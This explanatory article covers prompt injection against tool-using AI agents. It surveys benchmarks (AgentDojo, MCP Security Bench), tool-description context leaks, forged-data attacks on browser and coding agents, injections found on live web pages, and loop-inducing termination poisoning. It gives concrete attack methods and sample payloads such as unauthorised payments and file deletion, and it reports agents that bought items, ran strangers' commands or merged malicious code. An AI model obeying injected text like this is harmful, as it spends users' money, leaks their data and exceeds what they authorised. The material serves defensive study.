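# Prompt injection and AI agents' use of tools and resources: effects, signs, and defences that do not depend on detection

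## How an AI agent uses tools, and how text it reads can steer it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment function, and read what they return. Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on language models, in which the attacker places text where the model will read it and the model then acts for the attacker. The attacker needs no password or access to the model itself, and if the agent reads email, sending it an email can be enough.

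Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI assistant that reads emails from suppliers. The assistant has four tools: `search_mail` finds emails, `read_file` opens attachments and other documents, `send_email` sends email from the company's address, and `pay_invoice` moves money. An employee asks it to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. To do this, the assistant has to read text that the supplier wrote, which makes it both useful and open to attack.

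### The agent loop

The language model inside the assistant only produces text. The host, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions such as opening a mailbox or making a bank transfer. The host also builds the model's input, known as the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step. A request runs as follows.

1. The host assembles the context from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the four tools and the employee's request.
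2. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text giving a tool's name and the values to pass to it. Here it proposes `search_mail` with the supplier's name.
3. The host runs the call, unless it has a rule for refusing it.
4. The host adds the tool return, in this case the text of the supplier's email, to the end of the context.
5. The host gives the longer context back to the model, which proposes the next call: `read_file` for the attached invoice, then `pay_invoice`, then perhaps `send_email` to confirm. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, so the model itself usually decides when to stop.

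Commercial agents follow this pattern closely. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent forms each new input by adding the latest call and its output to the end of the entire previous input. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software says that the context accumulates standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation, and the inputs and outputs of every tool over a session. When space runs short, the host replaces the older part of the context with a summary.

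He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop as two short formulas:

$$H_t = (T_u,\ A_{1:t-1},\ O_{1:t-1}), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ are the tool returns so far. Together they make up the context $H_t$ at step $t$. The model, $\pi$, draws its next action $A_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on all of $H_t$. An attacker who controls part of a single tool return therefore changes the context at the next step and the probabilities of all later actions, without altering the model or the user's request.

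Because old returns stay in the context, the attacker gets more than one chance. An email that the office assistant opens at the start is still in the context when the model fills in the payment. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how attack success varied with when the injected text arrived, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. In undefended runs of four rounds, injected text achieved the attacker's goal 60.53% of the time when it arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks in each group, but a decline is what one would expect if earlier text has more chances to steer the model.

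The tools often come from outside the company. Many hosts connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In the July 2026 version, one host can run several clients, which exchange requests with the servers that offer the tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). A sample call in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains the name of a search tool, the search term "otters", and some details about the protocol and the client program, but no record of whose words led the model to make the call. A `pay_invoice` call in this format would look the same whether the employee's request or a sentence in a stranger's email had prompted it.

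### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Developers use markings to indicate which text the model should treat as authoritative. In the OpenAI interface that Bolin describes, each item in the initial input has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Tool returns have a separate marking, and models learn in training to treat the text inside it as information, not instructions. But the markings are part of the same stream of text as everything else, and although training makes the model tend to follow them, no mechanism enforces them.

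In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and careless software pastes it into a command that the database then runs. The fix is to send the command and the user's values separately, so that the database can never run a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program whose privileges somebody without them manages to use. The office assistant fits this description because it is allowed to pay invoices and can receive messages from strangers who are not.

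That argument is about how models work in principle. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested actual models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role markings and trained a simple classifier to identify the marking from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical in every version, the classifier could learn only what the markings did. They then applied it to real user messages wrapped in the marking for tool output. If the marking governed how the model represents text, these messages should have registered as tool output. Instead, four models of between 20 and 120 billion parameters went by how the text sounded. The classifier put the probability that the messages were user text at 76 to 88%, and never put tool output above 20%.

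This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. Only the text around the command changed, so the request itself is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper leaves open whether larger models share the weakness to the same degree.

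Models have become better at ignoring familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain injection in a web page, it succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs against most of the OpenAI models they tested, and in 26% against the worst. When the injection also imitated the model's own reasoning, it succeeded in 56 to 70% of runs against all of them. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised what known attacks look like but had not learned to keep track of where text comes from. If they are right, a model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

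### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, could be made to follow an instruction inside the passage instead. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but his post spread it. He hoped that model providers might one day accept instructions and data as separate inputs, as databases do. By April 2023 he had added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with then-current models.

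These early cases were direct injections, in which the attacker types into the application's own input. Indirect injection arrives through content that the application fetches or receives while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and its own test applications. In one case, text hidden from a web page's visitor could steer the chatbot when the visitor asked it about the page. David C gives the more everyday example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's software will score.

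The distinction between direct and indirect attacks matters because it changes who the victim is. To attack the office assistant directly, someone would need access to the box where employees type their requests. An indirect attack needs only an email, and an employee can set it off by using the assistant normally. Each new source of information the assistant can consult makes it more useful but also gives attackers another way to reach it.

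Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the two words interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. He defines jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters in a model, for instance to obtain instructions for something dangerous, and prompt injection as an attack that depends on an application joining trusted text to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. One attack can do both, but prompt injection doesn't require forbidden content. For example, the office assistant's job includes paying invoices, so an injection may get it to pay the wrong person even if its model refuses every dangerous request.

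### Who can write into an agent's context

Untrusted text is any text in the context that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. For the office assistant, this includes nearly everything `search_mail` returns and much of what `read_file` opens. Even an honest supplier's invoice is untrusted, because an attacker might have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

Email senders have the easiest route because they can send text to a chosen target without being asked. Web authors have to wait for an agent to fetch their page, though Greshake and colleagues note that they can improve their chances with the usual tricks for ranking high in search results. People who contribute to shared documents or public code also have to wait for an agent to read their text. Sometimes users deliver the text themselves by pasting in something they copied from a website.

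Tool operators control what their tools return and also write the tool descriptions, which normally go into the context before the model calls any tool. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-session, so the model may later receive different descriptions from the ones a company reviewed when it installed the tool. Publishers of skills are in an even stronger position, because a skill is a package of instructions that a host loads for the agent to follow when it handles some kind of task.

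An agent can also receive text from other agents. In Anthropic's software, a main agent can hand part of a job to a subagent and receive only its final response. This keeps the main agent's context short, but if something the subagent read has influenced that response, the influence can reach the main agent. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues anticipated a version of this, describing email assistants that could pass on an injection by reading one message and sending another, and applications that might store an injection in a memory they share with other applications.

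Knowing who wrote a piece of text does not always settle whether the assistant should obey it. When the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the supplier's email, the employee lets the supplier's document determine the amount and perhaps the account number. The definition of a successful defence used by He and colleagues excludes cases in which the user hands over a decision completely, such as by asking the assistant to carry out every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. An attacker who can edit the list has no need to trick the model. Many office tasks fall between handing over a decision completely and specifying everything, and for those tasks even a person can find it hard to say which parts of a document the assistant should obey.

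### How AgentDojo measures attacks

To measure how often injection works, researchers need a setting where an attack can do visible damage without hurting anyone. The most widely used is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and stored data. It includes user tasks, which a legitimate user might want done, such as paying a bill described in a text file, and injection tasks, which an attacker might want done, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text appears in places where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

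The first version pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9. This gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see whether the bill is paid and whether money has gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

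Three figures come out of this:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The last two need not add up to 100%. Suppose an email tries to make the office assistant send a second payment to a stranger. If the assistant pays only the real invoice, the run counts towards utility under attack. If it makes both payments, the run counts as a success for the attacker and not towards utility. If it pays nobody, the run counts towards neither, because the attack failed and the employee's bill is still unpaid.

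An attack success rate is hard to interpret without a measure of how well the agent does its user's tasks. An agent that refuses to open email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Weak models can also look safe because they fail at the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this in AgentDojo, in which the agent gets the attacker's task as an ordinary user request to see whether it is able to complete that task.

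AgentDojo's original scores are out of date. In mid-2024, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. The models and attacks have changed since, and so has the benchmark, which offered more than 900 pairings by June 2026. A success rate from AgentDojo therefore applies to one model, one set of attacks and one version of the tests, and comparisons are safest within a single study. The benchmark is still in use, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports results on both it and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which some of the instructions the agent finds in outside content are helpful and should be followed.

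## How injected text changes which tools an agent calls and what access it uses

To pay the paper supplier's invoice, the office assistant normally calls `search_mail`, `read_file`, `pay_invoice` and `send_email`, in that order. Injected text can change this run in four ways.

| Effect | What the office assistant does | What changes in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call | Emails a price list to a stranger as well as paying the invoice | A call appears that the task never needed |
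| Different tool | Pays through a newly connected payment service instead of `pay_invoice` | One tool takes another's place |
| Wrong argument | Calls `pay_invoice` with the attacker's account number | A value inside an expected call |
| Excess access | Opens the payroll files, or passes private details to a tool that could work without them | How much the assistant reads or hands over |

Most people picture prompt injection as causing an extra tool call. The supplier's email contains an instruction, the model treats it as part of its task, and the assistant sends a document to a stranger. The employee may notice nothing, because the invoice still gets paid.

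When two tools could do the same job, the model has little to choose by except the names and descriptions that their operators wrote, so a description can change which tool the assistant uses. If the company has connected a second payment service whose description presents it as the better choice, the assistant may send the payment there, and nothing in the employee's request rules that out.

A wrong argument is harder to spot. Write the run as a list of calls, each with a tool $f_i$ and the values $x_i$ that the model passes to it:

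$$(f_1, x_1),\ (f_2, x_2),\ (f_3, x_3),\ (f_4, x_4)$$

The control flow is the order of the tool calls, $f_1$ to $f_4$, and the data flow is the movement of values into those calls. The employee's request largely determines the control flow, but the values in `pay_invoice` come from the supplier's invoice. An attacker who swaps the account number changes $x_3$ but not any $f_i$, so a check that the assistant called only the expected tools in the expected order would miss the change.

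Excess access is possible because an agent's permissions usually cover more than any one task needs. The same `read_file` tool that opens an invoice can also open the payroll. Injected text may get the agent to open files the task doesn't need, look up a stored password, make a payment nobody asked for, or copy private information into a call that would have worked without it. The effects also combine. For example, an attacker who wants the payroll needs excess access to read it and usually an extra call to send it out.

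### When the attacker runs the tool

The email sender in these examples controls only one piece of text, while a tool's operator controls the tool's name, description, list of inputs and everything it returns. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what such an operator can achieve against agents that connect to tools through MCP.

The researchers started with 304 working tools from a public MCP platform and made 405 malicious ones by altering copies of them. They combined 65 user tasks, such as finding national parks with hiking trails, with six attack tasks, such as changing stored data or shutting down a running program. This produced 2,000 test cases. The tools really ran, and the researchers inspected the agent's workspace afterwards to see whether the attacker had succeeded.

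Five of the benchmark's twelve attack types use a single method, and the other seven combine two. Some put an instruction in a tool's description or in a document that an honest tool retrieves. Others put it in a tool's output, disguised as a message from the user or as an error saying the agent must do something else before it can get its result. False errors can also make an agent repeat the same call, which the next section covers. A malicious tool can imitate an honest tool's name, promote itself in its description, or return a message that sends the agent to a second malicious tool. It can also ask for an out-of-scope parameter, meaning an input its job does not require.

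The table gives attack success rates for eight of the twelve types. The averages are for all ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool description | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 18.4% |
| Instruction in a retrieved document | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| Return posing as the user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
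| Fabricated error message | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 85.3% |
| Out-of-scope parameter | 76.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Imitated name, then fabricated error | 14.6% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Promoted description, then out-of-scope parameter | 42.5% | 86.3% | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| Redirection to a second tool, then out-of-scope parameter | 53.8% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| All twelve types | 40.4% | 37.2% | 52.5% | 60.9% |

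GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in tool returns disguised as user messages or errors, but it filled in the out-of-scope parameter nearly every time. This is likely because it was trained to distrust instructions in tool returns, and a blank field in a tool's list of inputs does not look like an instruction. The attack that combines a promoted description with an out-of-scope parameter succeeds only if the agent picks the malicious tool over a legitimate one and then fills in the field, so GPT-5 must also have picked the promoted tool in at least 86% of those cases.

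The 76.5% average for out-of-scope parameters may overstate how often agents would reveal sensitive data. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues give, the extra field asks for the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive, and an agent that fills it in might still refuse to supply a password. In the plain version of this attack, the agent also had no legitimate tool to use instead. In the version with a promoted description, it had one, and the average fell to 42.5%.

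Zhang and colleagues conclude, as Debenedetti and colleagues did from AgentDojo, that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, with 86% of user tasks completed under attack and the highest average attack success rate of the ten models tested. GPT-5 is an exception, with 84% of user tasks completed and a below-average attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores each model by multiplying the share of user tasks completed under attack by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 has the highest score, 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) ≈ 0.53, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 0.34. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the individual rates are out of date.

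### Getting the agent to hand over its context

A tool normally receives only the values that the agent passes to it. A malicious payment service, for example, would receive an account number and an amount, but not the employee's conversation with the assistant. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stud
ies how a tool's name and description can get an agent both to choose the tool and to copy the agent's context into the call. Such an attack combines two of the four effects, the use of a different tool and excess access.

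The researchers trained a language model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools, and rewarded it when a test agent chose the tool and included the context. The resulting text reads like ordinary documentation and presents the extra information as something the tool needs. The researchers then tested it on simulated users, each with a request, a conversation history and a few legitimate tools.

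When the agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, it chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases where the attacker wanted the user's request, 89% for the conversation history and 86% for the list of installed tools. When it chose the tool, it copied the request almost word for word, with a similarity score of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Conversation histories scored 0.85, and the agent revealed 65% of the names on the tool list.

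Earlier attacks aimed only to get a tool chosen, and comparing one of them, ToolHijacker, with ContextLeak shows that getting the data is a separate problem. After Jia and colleagues adapted ToolHijacker, its tool was chosen in 69% of the tool-list cases, but when chosen it obtained only 29% of the names. Multiplying the two rates gives about 20% of all the names, compared with about 56% for ContextLeak.

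The descriptions also worked on models not used in the training. GPT-4.1 chose the malicious tool in 56 to 65% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 65 to 81% and GPT-5.1 in 67 to 85%, depending on the attacker's goal. Jia and colleagues also tested Anthropic's commercial coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases it copied most of the context, with a similarity of 0.77. The model may partly explain the lower selection rate, but Claude Code also had 20 tools to choose from, far more than most of the simulated users had, and the attack was a different version trained against another model.

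Four existing detectors, including one designed for MCP tools, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions, so they would have been little help to a company that screens tools before installing them. The attack still requires somebody to install the tool, and the tool's code has to send the data on to the attacker. Jia and colleagues did not test that last step in these experiments, since they measured only what the agent put into the call.

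### Disclosure through an honest tool

An attacker may need only the tools and access the agent already has. Suppose the office assistant can see the company's bank balance because it needs to know whether a payment will clear. A supplier's email claims that the auditors require the balance on every payment confirmation, so the assistant includes it in the confirmation it was already going to send. `send_email` works correctly and the assistant was allowed to see the balance, but it should not have sent the balance to the supplier.

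Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define this kind of disclosure formally:

$$\text{Violation}(d,s,p,r,f) = \text{present}(d) \wedge \text{generated}(d,f) \wedge \neg\,\text{allow}(s,d,p,r,f)$$

Here $d$ is a piece of data, $s$ is its source, $p$ is the purpose of the call, $r$ is the recipient and $f$ is the field in which the data ends up. A violation occurs when the model puts data from its context into the field and the policy does not allow that combination of source, purpose, recipient and field. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether the assistant may call `send_email`, but not whether it may include the bank balance in a message to a supplier.

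To test how often models make this mistake, the researchers gave them invented customer profiles listing age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to draft a neutral product offer. The tool had fields that could hold all four details, although the policy prohibited their use. The researchers varied the pressure to include the details over six levels, from empty fields with no memo to a memo claiming that a compliance lead had overridden the rules. They also varied the privacy policy over four levels, from no visible rule to an explicit ban that took precedence over any such memo. They ran each combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions.

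The models disclosed at least one prohibited detail in 60 of the 120 sessions, and in those 60 they gave away an average of 3.25 of the four details. The disclosure rate fell as the rules became clearer, from 67% with no visible rule to 60% with a general request to minimise data, 47% with a ban on the four fields and 27% with the strictest policy. The models broke the restriction in 40 of the 90 sessions in which they could see one.

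The two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing under the strictest policy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed information in four of six sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. A privacy rule written into the prompt may therefore work well with one model and poorly with another. The samples are too small to rank the models, and Dong and colleagues do not try to. Haiku had the lowest overall disclosure rate, at 5 of 24 sessions, but it produced a readable tool call in only 14 of those 24.

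The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the attacker's text. Twenty of the sessions had no memo, but Dong and colleagues report disclosure by policy and model, not by level of pressure. Some models may have filled in the fields because they were there, as GPT-5 did with out-of-scope parameters in MCP Security Bench. The researchers captured every call before it ran, so the figures show what models tried to send, and no real person's data was involved.

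### Forged facts: agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker forges information that the agent trusts, such as who wrote a message. The agent then relies on the forged information while doing its user's task. Unlike the memo in that experiment, the injected text contains no instructions for the model.

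The attack exploits the way hosts package tool returns. When the office assistant searches the mailbox, it receives each email as a record with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The email service fills in the sender field, so the assistant has some reason to trust it, but anyone can write anything in the body. Punctuation separates the fields and records. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by exact rules and treats everything in the body as plain text, but a language model reads it approximately. If the body contains text laid out like another email record, the model may mistake it for a second email.

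A stranger could use this to send the assistant an email that appears to contain a second email from the paper supplier, announcing a new bank account. The employee has asked the assistant to pay the supplier, so it pays the new account, which it takes to be the supplier's. It calls the same four tools in the same order, but the money goes to the stranger.

Choi and colleagues express the difference from an ordinary injection in two formulas. Let $I$ be the instructions in the context, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives inside $D_U$. In an instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

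$$LLM(I,(D_T,\ D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A,\ (D_T,\ D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

$$LLM(I,(D_T,\ D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I,\ (D_T \| D_A,\ D_U))$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one piece of text is embedded in another. In the second formula $I$ stays the same, so a defence that only keeps outside text from becoming an instruction does not prevent that kind of confusion. Ye and colleagues found that models judge whose text they are reading by how it sounds. This suggests that both kinds of confusion occur because the model infers the status of a passage from its appearance.

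The researchers demonstrated three attacks on products that people already use.

- On web pages, the agent receives a list of buttons with identifying numbers. A planted product review contained what looked like an entry for a harmless button but carried the number of the "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, asked only to summarise reviews, clicked to buy.
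- On GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, a comment from a stranger appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, told to apply the maintainer's fix, went to run the stranger's command on the developer's computer.
- In a proposed code change, the description contained a forged record of a tool call that had supposedly fetched the new code and found it harmless. The same three coding agents reviewed the fake code and moved to merge the real, malicious code.

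A corrupted fact can also affect the control flow. In the forged tool call example, the agent skipped a call that the task needed because it treated the forged call as one it had already made.

#### Why approval prompts helped little

Claude in Chrome asks the user before clicking, and the three coding agents ask by default before running a command. These requests for approval did not prevent the attacks. Claude in Chrome asked to click an element without identifying it or giving a reason, so a user could not tell whether the click was on "Buy Now" or on a button that loads more reviews.

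The coding agents gave more information, but it was based on the forgery. They explained that a maintainer had recommended the command, or that the new code had passed review, and a user who trusted the explanation would have approved. Choi and colleagues think users would probably approve, but this is their judgement rather than a measured rate. A developer could discover the fraud by reading the code change on GitHub, but would then be doing the job they had given to the agent.

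The same problem would arise if the office assistant asked the employee to approve a payment to "the paper supplier's new account". Asking helps only if the employee can compare the account number with a record that the email could not have influenced. Software can make that comparison too, by checking where an argument came from before it runs the tool call.

#### How often data injection works

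Choi and colleagues first tested six models on their own (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31 to 43% of cases with data in JSON, a common format with labelled fields, and in 33 to 100% of cases with web page data.

The researchers added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, while the 935 instruction injections already in the benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against the same agent. Anyone who had tested the agent only on instruction injections would have concluded that it was nearly immune to prompt injection.

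Defences that look for a change in the agent's behaviour did poorly. One uses a second model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because their actions did fit the request. Another has the agent settle on a plan before it reads any outside data, but 40.7% of attacks still succeeded because they did not change the plan. Only a strict version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each value came from, stopped every attack. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

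Randomising identifiers is a simpler defence that works in some cases. The button attack failed against OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, because the browser gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot guess in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, adding random tags to field names cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, while the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a made-up transaction in a total.

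Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all confirmed that the attack is valid, but that his team had not heard of any fix, released or planned. The outlet knew of no public report of anyone using agent data injection outside research.

### Injections on the open web

Researchers have found many ordinary injections on public websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) describes ten that the security company Forcepoint found on live pages. Five were meant to make an agent do one of the following: make a $5,000 PayPal payment, direct donations to a payment link, delete files, reveal a secret API key (a password that programs use), or go to a site's administration page. The other five were meant only to change what an AI system would write, for example by making it recommend a particular website or refuse to answer.

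Some of the ten look more like jokes or experiments than crimes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is to repeat the word "cows". The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking puzzle. Sewani considers the PayPal injection ready for immediate use because it includes an exact amount and steps. We can infer from those details what its author wanted, or wanted readers to think, but not whether any agent would comply. He also writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but his evidence consists of the pages themselves, and he identifies no victim and no agent that acted on them.

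Google reported on a much larger search in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. They had Google's Gemini model sort the matches by intent and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading, which would waste their computation.

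A small number of injections tried to steal data, and several tried to delete files, but Google found little sophistication in either group. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and co-authors, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections. Many were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose AI bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and 157 contained destructive commands or something similar.

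The team also ran 5,200 trials to see whether 13 models would follow such injections when summarising a page. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. These trials tested summarising, so they do not show how often an agent with a payment tool would make a payment.

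The three studies show that people are placing injections where agents will read them, that some of those people want money or data, and that most of the attempts are crude. None of the studies documents harm. All three relied on searching for known phrases, which would probably miss a forged sender or a flattering tool description because neither has to contain an order.

Public web pages also provide little evidence about injection by email, which is how an attacker would most easily reach the office assistant. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. According to The Hacker News, a single crafted email could make Copilot leak internal files without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody reported an attack that had used it.

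## How injected text makes an agent retry and fail to stop

An attacker can also try to keep an agent from finishing its task without changing the task itself. In one crude attempt that Google found, a website directed agents to a page that never finishes loading. Subtler attacks affect how the agent judges its own progress. For example, the office assistant might pay the right supplier the right amount and then keep checking that it has made the payment.

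### How a run ends

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent's run usually ends. In some agents, such as the early open-source agent AutoGPT, the run stops when the model judges that the task is complete. In others, such as the office assistant, it stops when the model gives an answer without calling another tool. In a third group, it stops on an outside check, when a programmer's tests pass, the result matches a known value, or a person approves it.

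If the model decides when to stop, whether by assessing its progress or by calling no more tools, it bases this decision on its context, which includes what its tools return. A sentence in the supplier's email can therefore make the model less likely to stop, just as it can make a payment more likely.

An outside check is harder to influence, provided it relies on evidence the attacker did not write. To check that an invoice has been paid, it could use a bank record but not a confirmation from the supplier. Many tasks have no such check. Nobody can write a test for whether a report on the paper market is thorough enough, for example, and according to Xu and colleagues the vast majority of production systems leave the decision to the model.

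### Termination poisoning and step amplification

Xu and colleagues call an attack on this decision termination poisoning. The injected text makes the agent judge a finished task unfinished, so it carries on. They measure the effect by step amplification:

$$\text{step amplification} = \frac{T'}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent takes without the attack, and $T'$ is the number with the attack. The office assistant normally pays an invoice in five steps (four tool calls and a final answer). If a note in the invoice makes it reopen the file, search for earlier invoices and look for a second confirmation, and it takes twelve steps in total, the amplification is 12/5 = 2.4.

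The ratio does not account for the task's normal length. In one of the paper's illustrations, GPT-4o normally needs two steps to name the largest ocean on Earth, but eight when it reads an injected instruction to verify its own verification. That is an amplification of 4, but only six extra steps. A programming job that normally takes 200 steps would have to take 800 to reach the same amplification. The cost of the extra steps also depends on how much text the model processes at each one, which the next section covers.

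### Four kinds of repetition

An agent can repeat itself in several ways:

- It retries a call that seems to have failed. `read_file` returns an error instead of the invoice, so the assistant calls it again. Real services fail too, so this is often the right thing to do.
- It adds needless verification. The payment has gone through, but text in the invoice persuades the assistant to confirm the amount from more sources.
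- It follows an invented sequence of stages. A document or a tool presents the job as having several more phases, and the assistant works through them.
- It circles between tools or agents. One tool's return sends the assistant to a second tool, whose return sends it back, or two agents keep answering each other.

Some of this repetition happens even when the assistant correctly judges that its task is unfinished. For example, a malicious tool could withhold an invoice until the assistant has called it six times. A better model might avoid repeatedly verifying a completed payment, but better judgement about completion wouldn't help here, because the assistant really doesn't have the invoice yet. It would need some other indication that the invoice isn't worth a sixth call.

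### Early experiments with loops

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents malfunction without asking them to do anything forbidden. They ran 144 test cases on emulated agents, using a language model to simulate more than 300 tools. When they added a command to the user's instruction telling the agent to repeat its last action, the share of tasks that failed rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

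These were direct injections, because the command was part of the user's instruction. The researchers tested indirect injection on two working agents, one that handled Gmail and one that analysed CSV files (plain-text spreadsheets). The command stopped the Gmail agent from completing its tasks in 90% of cases when placed in the user's instruction, but in only 20% when placed in an incoming email. It stopped the CSV agent in 85% of cases when placed in the user's instruction, but never when placed in a CSV file.

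Emails that told the Gmail agent to take a specific wrong action worked 60% of the time, so the agent was not immune to email injection in general. A bare order to repeat something may make little sense in the middle of an email. The researchers also found no lasting effect. When the record of a successful attack remained in the agent's memory, the agent carried out ten later instructions normally.

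*Breaking Agents* measured how often tasks failed. Termination poisoning does not necessarily make a task fail, and many of the injected texts give the model a reason to treat the task as unfinished instead of ordering the model to repeat itself.

### What LoopTrap measured

In a May 2026 study, Xu and colleagues tried ten strategies for supplying such reasons, in four families. Three strategies misstate how much of the task is complete. Three exploit biases that models share with people, such as deference to authority or reluctance to waste effort already spent. Two make the task seem to require endless checks or circular prerequisites, and two use praise or an invented score to encourage more work.

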